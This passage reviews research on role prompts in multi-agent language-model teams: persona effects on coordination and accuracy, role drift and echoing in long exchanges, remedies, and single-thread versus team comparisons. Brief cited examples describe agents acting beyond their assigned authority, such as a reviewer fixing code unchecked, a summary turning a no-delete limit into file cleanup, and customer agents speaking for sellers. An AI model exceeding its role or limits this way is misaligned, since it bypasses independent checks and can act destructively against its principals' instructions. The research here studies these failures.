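Some role prompts make threads behave differently even though they contain nothing about the decision. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten threads a guessing game that researchers had used with people. In each round, every thread guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The threads don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

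Threads that all use the same strategy tend to fail. Suppose the guesses of ten threads must add up to 137. If every thread guesses 14, the total is 140, which is too high. If they all move to 13, the total is 130, which is too low, and they can go back and forth forever. They would reach 137 if, for example, seven threads guessed 14 and three guessed 13. Ten threads that always make the same guess can succeed only if the target is a multiple of ten.

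Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, all on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Every prompt recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range, and the plain condition added nothing. In the persona condition, the prompt opened with a paragraph about a character, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third condition, the prompt included a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust its own guesses to complement them.

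To test whether the threads had come to differ, Riedl first subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. In the example, the share is 13.7, so a thread that keeps guessing 14 is slightly above it. Riedl then fitted three statistical models to these differences. The simplest allows only for round-to-round changes that affect the whole group. The next also gives each thread its own typical level, and the most detailed lets each thread's guesses rise or fall at a different rate. A group counts as differentiated if knowing which thread made a guess improves the fit by more than chance would.

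More groups passed this test with personas than without, and more still with the added instruction. Some plain groups passed too. Their threads began with identical prompts, but random sampling could give them different early guesses, and each thread's own guesses stayed in its context. Riedl attributes the differences in plain groups to this kind of noise and temporary drift, and those in persona groups to stable preferences linked to the characters. In one thread, for instance, the reason given for starting near the middle was the character's experience of herding cattle.

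Riedl also measured synergy, meaning information that several threads carry together but none carries alone. For example, suppose two threads each guess high or low, and the next total is too high when their guesses match and too low when they differ. Neither guess alone helps predict the total's direction, but the two together predict it perfectly. One of Riedl's measures takes each pair of threads and calculates how much information their current guesses together give about their next guesses, beyond what either gives alone. Another calculates how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each thread's guess predicts that next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data to account for chance patterns.

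All three conditions showed signs of synergy, but synergy did not always mean useful cooperation. On the measure for pairs, 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups showed significant synergy, but only 18% of groups with the added instruction did. Yet the groups with the added instruction were the only ones in which the guesses of three threads, taken together, clearly helped to predict the group's next error. Riedl takes this as a sign that these groups were better aligned on the shared goal.

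Overall success on GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Groups with high synergy were more likely to succeed only if their threads also had a lot of overlapping information. An analysis of whether the added instruction raised success indirectly, by increasing synergy, fell just short of significance.

Riedl repeated the experiment on other models, with 100 groups per condition, and some of them did succeed more often with personas.

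| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Gains of 15 and 20 points are larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. However, Qwen3's threads often got stuck repeating the same reasoning about the other players, so Riedl added a line to their prompts telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

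Which characters a group contained and how varied they were made no detectable difference. This suggests that the personas worked as labels that made otherwise identical threads behave differently, and that details such as Andrej's knowledge of quantum computing didn't matter. Giving each thread a different colour or number might have worked as well, but Riedl did not test this. No group received the added instruction without personas, so the experiment can't show what the instruction would have done alone.

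### Whether the thread is right more often

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) found that none of 162 roles made open models significantly more accurate than having no role, and some made them less accurate. This contradicted early claims that expert personas improve accuracy. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, with each role and with none. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others.

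Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could always use the best role for each question. This is weak evidence that the right persona unlocks hidden expertise, because with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some role will often be right by luck. The programs they built to choose a role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

More recent tests have found small effects in both directions. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Each step up in specialisation, for example from "history" to "ancient history", was associated with a gain of 0.8 percentage points. A separate model wrote these specialised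 personas after reading each question, so part of the gain could come from a hint about the topic.

Irrelevant details sometimes lowered accuracy by more than expertise raised it. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points with the worst of the several names or colours tried on a task. That figure overstates the typical effect, but irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average. This is a reason to leave such details out of a role prompt if the task has a right answer.

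Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on average, even when the expertise was relevant. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. For example, when asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but counted only nine favourable outcomes when given a mathematics expert persona.

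The same personas improved other kinds of work, raising scores for extracting information and for writing, where format and tone count. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona also raised models' refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen habits learned when developers train a model to follow instructions, and can interfere with recalling facts learned earlier. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly, and their models were small.

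For newer models, the evidence on how roles affect accuracy is inconclusive. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the main grader scored GPT-5.4 higher for factual correctness with a role and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lower. When other models regraded a sample, the overall direction of the effect depended on the grader. Xiao and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy on GPT-4o mini, which scored 4.05 both without a role and with a generic expert prompt. All these tests used single threads, and a debate between personas adds the effect of exchanging answers.

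### Why tools and documents matter more than titles

A role title does so little for accuracy because it contains almost no information about the task. The prompt "You are an expert in tax law" contains no tax law, but it makes the kind of text an expert might write more probable. It may bring out the relevant rule if the weights encode it, just as the words "as a data scientist" brought out the warning about fluids. Otherwise, the reply may just sound more expert. When Ji and colleagues examined 321 replies in which their largest Qwen model had added unsupported specifics while playing a role, the most common additions were statistics and names of people or institutions.

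A document can supply facts that the weights do not contain. So can a tool, because the program adds the tool's result to the context. The title "senior accountant" would not give the restaurant-bill reviewer any information about the bills in yen, but the user's request would. Running the function in a Python interpreter would expose the missing cent.

Tests of skills, the instruction files that coding tools can load into a thread, support this reasoning. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), agents working on financial tasks scored 0.366 on average without skills and 0.528 with human-curated skills. The gain was 0.278 in portfolio construction and 0.218 in risk management, where the skills included tested programs for the calculations, but only 0.054 in the analysis of companies' fundamentals.

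Skills that the model wrote for itself raised the average only to 0.371, a change that could be due to chance. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised the share of tasks solved by 18.2 to 24.8 points on three set-ups, while self-written skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. One thread wrote each self-written skill, and a fresh thread used it without seeing the reasoning behind it. A self-written skill is longer and more specific than a job title, but neither gives the model new facts from outside.

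Models can write useful skills if they have something to learn from. *Learning by Doing* (2026) automatically compiles skills from runs that have passed a check, so the skills can record what worked. On the AppWorld benchmark, such skills raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate on whole scenarios from 50.3% to 72.8% at its lowest reasoning effort setting. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, three recent models did better with skills at the lowest effort than without them at the highest. On a third benchmark, however, more reasoning helped GPT-6 Luna more than skills did. It solved 21.6% of tasks with skills at the lowest effort and 38.9% without them at the highest.

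These experiments compare skills with no skills. Directly comparing skills with personas would be more convincing, but the gains from skills are much larger than any gains from expert titles in the accuracy tests.

A role prompt can also work through tools, by changing which documents a thread finds. Brennan and Cheong built a research assistant with six personas that search an archive of about 6,900 documents. They dropped an early set of vivid characters because a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably have run almost the same search. Each new role specifies where to start, how to word a query, how to rank the results and what to ignore. For example, one role traces networks of co-authors and gives low priority to single-author work. Another looks for accounts of how systems were built and skips theory that mentions no real system.

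If two such threads retrieve different documents, their answers may differ because of those documents as well as the persona. Brennan and Cheong predict that roles will differ most when they rely on features visible in a single document, such as technical vocabulary, because the archive supports only keyword search. They have published the design and this prediction, but no figures yet for how much the retrieved documents overlap.

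## Does a role last through a long exchange?

Most experiments on role prompts measure a single reply or a short exchange. In a team, a thread may reply dozens of times while its role prompt stays the same length. If the reviewer in the restaurant-bill team has a 200-token role prompt, the prompt makes up 10% of the context at 2,000 tokens and 0.5% at 40,000.

### Why a role can weaken

When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the tokens so far, and these weights add up to 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked the share that went to the system prompt:

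π(t) = α(t,1) + … + α(t,|s|)

Here |s| is the length of the system prompt in tokens and α(t,i) is the weight on token i at step t. If a head spread its weights evenly, π(t) would equal |s|/t and fall smoothly. In the plotted head, from the small model LLaMA2-7B, π(t) stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Text from the other party therefore seems to matter more than length alone. The role weakened as attention to the system prompt fell, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

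Two threads of one model also have very similar inputs. Suppose their role prompts are r₁ and r₂, and they have exchanged a series of messages H. The first thread draws its next message from P(y | r₁, H) and the second from P(y | r₂, H). The weights are identical, and so is H, apart from the labels that mark which messages are the thread's own. The only other differences are the role prompts and any private notes and tool results, which become a smaller part of the input as H grows. The threads also share the same trained habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links drift to these habits, arguing that without a human partner a model's character settles into the manner that training reinforced most.

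### CAMEL's two threads

Li, Hammoud and colleagues ran into the problem in *CAMEL* in 2023, when they set two threads of GPT-3.5-turbo to work together without a human. A person supplied an idea, such as building a trading program, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate model call turned the idea into a specific task. The trader's thread, called the AI user, then gave instructions, and the programmer's thread, called the AI assistant, carried them out.

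The role prompts spelled out this division. The user had to send one instruction at a time, with any input it required, and could not ask questions. The assistant had to begin each reply with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." Its prompt included the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" When the task was complete, the user had to reply with only an agreed marker.

Li, Hammoud and colleagues generated 25,000 such conversations on general tasks and still found four recurring failures:

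- In role flipping, the assistant started giving instructions and the user followed them.
- The assistant sometimes repeated an instruction without carrying it out.
- It also gave what they called flake replies, which promised to do something and contained no work.
- The two threads could thank each other or say goodbye endlessly. In some of these loops, the messages even mentioned that the conversation was stuck.

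The paper illustrates the failures with examples, so it is unclear how common each one was. The program ended a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, if the user gave none for three rounds, or after 40 messages. These rules limited how long a failure could continue but didn't restore the roles.

The conversations could still produce good results. When human judges compared CAMEL's solutions with single replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, they preferred CAMEL's in 76.3% of votes and the single replies in 10.4%. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each conversation into the final solution and may have improved it.

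### Measuring drift between two copies

Li, Liu and colleagues measured what such anecdotes describe. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one copy might be told to reply joyfully and the other to reply in French. To test the French-speaking copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and generated a new answer. A short program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. They wrote 100 system prompts, and a program could check the answers for each one in this way.

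In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the tested copy followed its own prompt less as the conversations went on and increasingly followed its partner's, which it could pick up only from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5-turbo held to its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%. Both models are now several generations old.

More recent work finds similar movement between roles in larger teams. *ATC* (2026) examined records from two multi-agent benchmarks and scored each turn on how far it departed from the assigned role and how far it moved into another agent's. The two scores correlated at 0.76, which suggests that threads often take on a teammate's role. We would expect some correlation, though, because a turn that resembles another role will usually resemble its assigned role less.

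*Drift No More* (2026) examined 200 conversations, each with more than 100 turns among ten threads of the small model Qwen3-8B. Three stronger models labelled the turns. Their labels differed most on turns where a thread did something helpful that was outside its authority. For example, if the restaurant-bill reviewer fixed the missing cent itself, the code would improve, but no independent thread would have checked the fix.

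### Back to the default, or away from it

A thread that loses its role may take on its partner's manner or return to the model's ordinary assistant manner. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by using a fixed list of user messages, so there was no second model to imitate. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They then cut each dialogue off at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point.

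As the dialogues went on, the replies became less faithful to the character in knowledge and style. On a personality questionnaire, the models' scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model without a persona. The change was greater when the user messages were practical requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan, than when they were questions about the character. This is discouraging for teams of agents, whose messages are mostly about work. The role prompt was still in the context in full, since none of the dialogues came close to filling it.

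In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested models with no role prompt and measured how far the models drifted from their default character. Brennan and Cheong cite the paper as showing drift in the opposite direction, back to the default.

The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations (the numbers inside the network) during the replies. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for ordinary replies to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas, with another model playing the user. The tested models stayed in the assistant range during coding and writing conversations but moved well outside it when the conversation was about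 emotional problems or the nature of AI.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but little of the change from the previous reply. Models stayed near the default when users asked for bounded tasks or technical explanations. Roles such as reviewer, evaluator and analyst were already near that end of the axis, so a reviewer that returns to the default may sound almost the same. It is more likely to lose a specific restriction, such as the instruction not to rewrite the code, which would be harder to notice.

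Long coding sessions can also change a model's manner. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied the context at various points in real sessions with Claude Code and Codex and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session one answered "Python". A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

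The drop often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so working material in general probably caused it. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models near the default, but they looked at activations during much shorter conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after the work. In both studies and in *Persistent Personas?*, recent text strongly affected the model's manner, and the direction of drift depended on that text and on where the model started.

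### Echoing

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, counted how often one agent adopts its counterpart's role. They had customer agents negotiate with sellers over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals and tools, and they shared only their messages. In one conversation, the hotel confirmed a booking for a Mr Smith. The customer agent then confirmed the same booking to Mr Smith and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

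The experiments tested 22 customer set-ups against three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged the completed conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. The table shows the share of conversations with echoing for some of the customer models. Ranges run from the kind of negotiation where the model echoed least to the kind where it echoed most.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
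|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

The choice of judge affects these figures. On a sample in which GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In medical consultations between a doctor agent and a patient agent, most models never echoed.

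It is hard to tell whether these agents were imitating their partners or returning to a trained habit. Developers train models to serve customers, so a customer agent that starts to sound like a hotel clerk could be doing either. In one negotiation over a supply of batteries, the seller had no details of the product, and the customer agent wrote a complete $320,000 sales offer itself. The customer agent had no such offer to copy, which suggests habit. Customers also echoed more than sellers did, as the habit explanation predicts, but Shekkizhar and colleagues had chosen three sellers that rarely echoed, which could also explain the difference.

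The effect of losing a role on the outcome also varies. One customer agent began speaking for the car dealer and offered a car for $35,000, though the dealer had priced it at $36,000 with the same extras. The dealer agreed, so the mistake saved the customer $1,000. Nearly all conversations ended in a completed deal whether or not the roles held, so the problem would not show up in completion rates.

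Most of these pairs used two different models. The rates therefore show that role reversal doesn't require shared weights, but they can't show whether it happens more often in same-model teams.

### What helps

Repeating the role is the best-tested remedy. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD describing a school day to a friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four judging models rated the student on 18 symptoms. In some conversations, the program added a message to the student's thread only and removed it after the next reply.

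| Added message | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona again | 35–38% |
| An instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

Adding the first two messages only when the ratings had shifted worked no better than adding them on a fixed schedule. The 87% probably overstates what a team could expect, because the model that wrote those instructions was given the student's scores on each symptom, and the researchers used the same scores to measure success. Still, it makes sense to tell a reviewer that it has started rewriting code, rather than only repeat that it is a reviewer.

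The placement of the reminder matters too. Shekkizhar and colleagues added it to the end of the agent's own last message in the history. The model then began to include the reminder in its replies, and the role confusion often got worse. Li, Liu and colleagues instead repeated the system prompt before the user's messages, which reduced drift in later rounds but used up context and slightly lowered scores on exam questions.

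Warnings in the original prompt are less reliable. Shekkizhar and colleagues told some customer agents that they represented only the customer and weren't responsible for the hotel's business. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed about as often as before, and the results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

Structured replies worked better. The agent had to write its role in one field and its message in another, and the program passed on only the message. This put the role in the context just before each message. Echoing fell to an average of 9% across 24 set-ups with GPT and Claude models. The test left out Gemini models, which included the worst performer, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the overall rates.

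The evidence for shorter threads is mostly indirect. Personas were stronger after short dialogues than after long ones, and echoing usually began after several turns. A limit of five or six turns might therefore prevent many role reversals. It would do less to prevent the changes Ding and colleagues found, which were often present from the first measurement. Shorter threads also lose useful history. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same coding task, those with the long history made more accurate tool calls.

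The evidence for restarting from a summary is weaker. Coding tools do something similar through compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary when the context fills up. Ding and colleagues found that compaction did not reliably restore the assistant manner. A short scripted exchange, with a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the desired reply, restored it in nearly every model they tested. Control exchanges suggested that much of this effect may have come from interrupting the conversation, regardless of the wording used.

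Summaries can also change the instructions they are meant to preserve. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a summary turns an order not to delete anything outside one folder into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. An orchestrator can avoid this by copying the role prompt and its restrictions word for word and summarising only the rest.

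### Which failures remain in 2026

Gradual drift persists. Leins and colleagues found it in tests that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their remedies removed it completely. Threads also still take over one another's jobs, according to *ATC* and *Drift No More*, although *Drift No More* used a small model from 2025. Full role reversal may have become rarer, since GPT-5 echoed far less than GPT-4o, but that comparison comes from 2025 and from bargaining between agents with different goals. The main evidence for repeated instructions, empty promises and endless thanks is still CAMEL's GPT-3.5 conversations. Orchestrators can stop such loops with a message limit, as CAMEL did, whatever model they use.

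## Does a team of role-prompted threads do better than one thread?

A team usually generates more text than a single thread, and extra text can improve an answer by itself. TeamLLM made 34 calls on a task that one thread can finish in six. To test whether separate roles and contexts add anything, researchers need to compare the team with a stronger baseline. This might be one thread that takes all the roles in turn, one thread with more tokens for reasoning, or a majority vote over several independent answers (self-consistency). A comparison has a matched budget if the team and the baseline are allowed to use the same amount of computation, measured in samples or tokens.

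### When one thread can reproduce a team

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues prove that a same-model team is sometimes equivalent to a single thread that takes the team's roles in turn. They describe a run of the team as follows:

1. The history starts as h₀, the task.
2. At step t, a routing rule chooses an agent i on the basis of the history so far, hₜ₋₁.
3. The program calls the model b with that agent's role prompt pᵢ and the history. The model returns the message mₜ with probability b(mₜ | pᵢ, hₜ₋₁).
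4. If the message contains a tool call, the program runs the tool and gets a result rₜ.
5. The program appends mₜ and rₜ to the history, which becomes hₜ.

The single thread goes through the same steps, but one conversation holds the history and the program swaps in the right role prompt before each call. The proposition is that both procedures give every possible transcript the same probability if three conditions hold. Tools must return the same result for the same input. The routing rule may depend only on the history and the tool results. Finally, the model must choose its tokens by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable one, or both runs must use the same random numbers.

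The proof is by induction. Both procedures start from h₀. Suppose that after t − 1 steps they have the same distribution over histories. Given any one history, the routing rule chooses the same agent in both, so both call the same model with the same role prompt and the same text. The next message therefore has the same distribution, and so does the tool result. It follows that the two procedures also agree after t steps, and so on to the end. (The condition on random numbers is stricter than necessary. Independent draws from one distribution already have the same distribution, and sharing the random numbers would make the two transcripts identical word for word.)

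The proof is short because it makes a strong assumption, that every agent sees the whole history. In the restaurant-bill team, the reviewer sees only the request, the specification and the finished code. If v(h) is that part of the history, the reviewer's message is drawn from b(m | p₃, v(h)). A single thread would draw it from b(m | p₃, h), where h also includes the coder's abandoned drafts. These are different distributions, so the proposition doesn't cover this team or any other whose threads can't see each other's contexts. It also doesn't show which arrangement would do better.

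Similarly, Li (2026) argues in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* that one agent can replace a team if the team's exchanges can run in sequence without losing information, no agent has private text, and all agents use the same model. Pipelines and writer-critic loops meet these conditions, but teams that need independent samples or hidden information do not. Li also rules out debates because the agents have opposing aims, although Xu and colleagues' proposition would cover a debate whose speakers take turns and see everything.

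Goldberg likewise requires private text before calling a system multi-agent, so the teams that one thread can replace exactly are roughly those Goldberg would describe as a single agent with several labels.

### One thread in every role

Xu and colleagues then tested how well the replacement works in practice. They took workflows from two programs that design teams automatically, the earlier AFlow and their own OneFlow. In OneFlow, one model proposes a change to the workflow and a second revises the proposal to save money. The program tries each new version on a fifth of the benchmark's questions, for up to 20 rounds. This tends to produce fewer agents with longer prompts.

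The table shows scores for each finished workflow when it ran as separate calls and when one thread took all the roles, with the cost in dollars in brackets. HumanEval and MBPP contain programming problems, GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, and HotpotQA and DROP contain questions about texts.

| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, one thread | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
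| HumanEval | 90.1 (0.20) | 91.1 (0.20) | 91.6 (0.03) | 92.1 (0.02) |
| MBPP | 78.8 (0.39) | 78.8 (0.28) | 81.1 (0.07) | 81.4 (0.06) |
| GSM8K | 93.6 (1.13) | 92.9 (0.70) | 93.0 (0.62) | 93.3 (0.39) |
| MATH | 55.6 (2.34) | 53.8 (2.04) | 53.4 (0.82) | 54.1 (0.68) |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 (1.44) | 68.4 (0.53) | 73.5 (0.28) | 73.5 (0.28) |
| DROP | 83.1 (0.77) | 81.1 (0.35) | 81.1 (0.32) | 81.7 (0.28) |

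OneFlow's workflows did at least as well in one thread as in several on all six benchmarks, but AFlow's did worse on four. The largest drop, from 72.1 to 68.4 on HotpotQA, was much larger than the variation between repeated runs. This may be because some workflows combine several answers. In a single thread, the model writes the second answer with the first in its context, so the answers are no longer independent.

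Plain step-by-step reasoning scored only 73.3 on MBPP and 87.1 on GSM8K, so dividing the work into stages helped, but the stages didn't need separate threads. A vote over five independent answers scored 92.6 on GSM8K, almost as high as the staged workflows, but it cost $1.27.

One reason for caution is that all these scores come from GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models. The single-thread costs are also only estimates. Xu and colleagues couldn't control caching on OpenAI's servers, so they counted each token in the final conversation once, as if rereading it were free. The experiment also differs slightly from the proof, because it added each role prompt as a user message at the end of the conversation, which suits prompt caching, instead of putting it in the system prompt's place.

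Xu and colleagues ran a second test on Qwen-3 8B, where they could measure speed directly. On HumanEval, AFlow's workflow solved 86.8% of the problems when run as separate calls and 90.5% when run in one thread. The time per problem was almost the same, at 55.0 and 53.5 seconds respectively. In this test the separate calls did not include the earlier conversation, so the single thread had more text to work from. The shared history probably helped with programming but seems to have hurt performance on HotpotQA.

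Li also had GPT-4o mini play every role in a single reply, with a labelled section for each, similar to Solo Performance Prompting. The single reply scored 92% on GSM8K and 88% on HotpotQA, compared with 94% and 84% for a team of three or four threads. It used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long on average. Both versions scored 100% on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so a critic that caught bugs other than syntax errors would not have raised the score.

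Li's single-agent replacement works less well for large teams. The agent has to choose among skills, which here hold the role instructions. It chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused much of the difficulty. With 20 clearly different skills, the models always chose correctly, but accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the 20 skills formed ten confusable pairs. An orchestrator that picks from 200 subagents by reading their descriptions would face much the same problem, so these results are better evidence against long lists of options than for using teams.

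### Equal thinking budgets

Instead of taking several roles, a single thread can spend the team's whole budget on one line of reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single thread has in its context, and M the messages that a team's threads pass on. The messages are written from C, so M = g(C). By a standard result called the data processing inequality, M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

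I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Likewise, the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M. Whatever rule the last thread in a team uses to predict Y from M, a single thread with access to C could generate M itself and apply the same rule, with the same error rate, and it might also have a better rule available.

This argument is about ideal predictors, but a real model may overlook a fact in a long context and notice it in a short message, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The argument also assumes that the threads add no outside information. A reviewer who runs the restaurant-bill function and sees that the shares add up to 99.99 adds a result that was not in C.

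Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on two sets of questions that require chaining several facts, using Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single thread could use the whole thinking budget, while the team's threads had to divide it. The table gives average accuracy for four of the five team designs. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and one worker handles each. The role team has two solvers, a fact extractor, and a skeptic.

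| Thinking tokens allowed | One thread | Sequential team | Role team | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither a single thread nor a team can do useful reasoning. At 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the single thread leads. By 10,000 tokens, three of the four teams have nearly caught up, presumably because a quarter of the budget is then enough for a full attempt at the question.

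The token budgets were upper limits, and the single thread often stayed well below them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, it used fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average and the sequential team used about twice as many, though Google's token counts are approximate. The single thread's lead therefore didn't come from using more tokens. On the harder set of questions, however, debate usually had the highest accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example 47.0% against the single thread's 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Asking the single thread to analyse the question at greater length raised its accuracy to 45.5%.

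The errors help explain the overall result. On the same questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team alone was right in 72 cases and the single thread alone was right in 124. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single thread's, so it sometimes found an answer that the single thread had missed. But it also drifted from the question's conditions. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

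Tran and Kiela then damaged the context on purpose. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single thread. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single thread still did better. Few real contexts contain 70% random tokens, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't show how often the exception matters.

### Debate against a vote

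In the debate method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several threads answer a question independently, read one another's answers and then revise their own. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) used 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, to compare debate with voting. Three threads debated for three rounds, producing nine replies, while voting used nine independent replies from the same model.

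| Task | One reply | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |

Debate was clearly better than a single reply, but it did not beat the vote. The only significant difference between the two, on CommonsenseQA, favoured the vote. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debaters have to read each other's answers, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

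Debate does correct mistakes. Threads changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed-model teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the threads read each other's answers once, and further rounds added nothing. However, voting on the same nine replies works as well without any exchange.

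The model in Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, shows what limits a vote. Let ε be the chance that one reply is wrong. With probability ρ, all N replies share the same outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they are independent. For odd N, the vote then fails with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ) · P(more than half of N independent replies are wrong)

If ε is 20% and the replies are independent, a vote over nine fails 2.0% of the time. If the replies are correlated with ρ = 0.3, it fails 7.4% of the time, and no number of extra votes can bring this below 6%. Threads that share a model are likely to share some of its mistakes, so adding votes eventually stops helping. Debate could in principle do better by exposing a shared mistake, but in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments it didn't do so often enough to beat voting.

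Long exchanges can also make a team look worse than it is if they overflow the context. In this comparison, debate at first scored 1.8 points below a vote that used the same spread of temperatures. Five models wrote such long reasoning that the transcripts exceeded the available context, and the threads returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran those cases with more context, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

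Results for larger models are similar, though the budgets were not matched. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a vote over five answers with teams designed automatically by six programs, including AFlow, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vote was more accurate on most benchmarks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. However, the teams gained substantially on a set of very hard mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the designs and found that many roles were redundant and that many teams did little more than sample repeatedly and vote.

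### Personas and the diversity ladder

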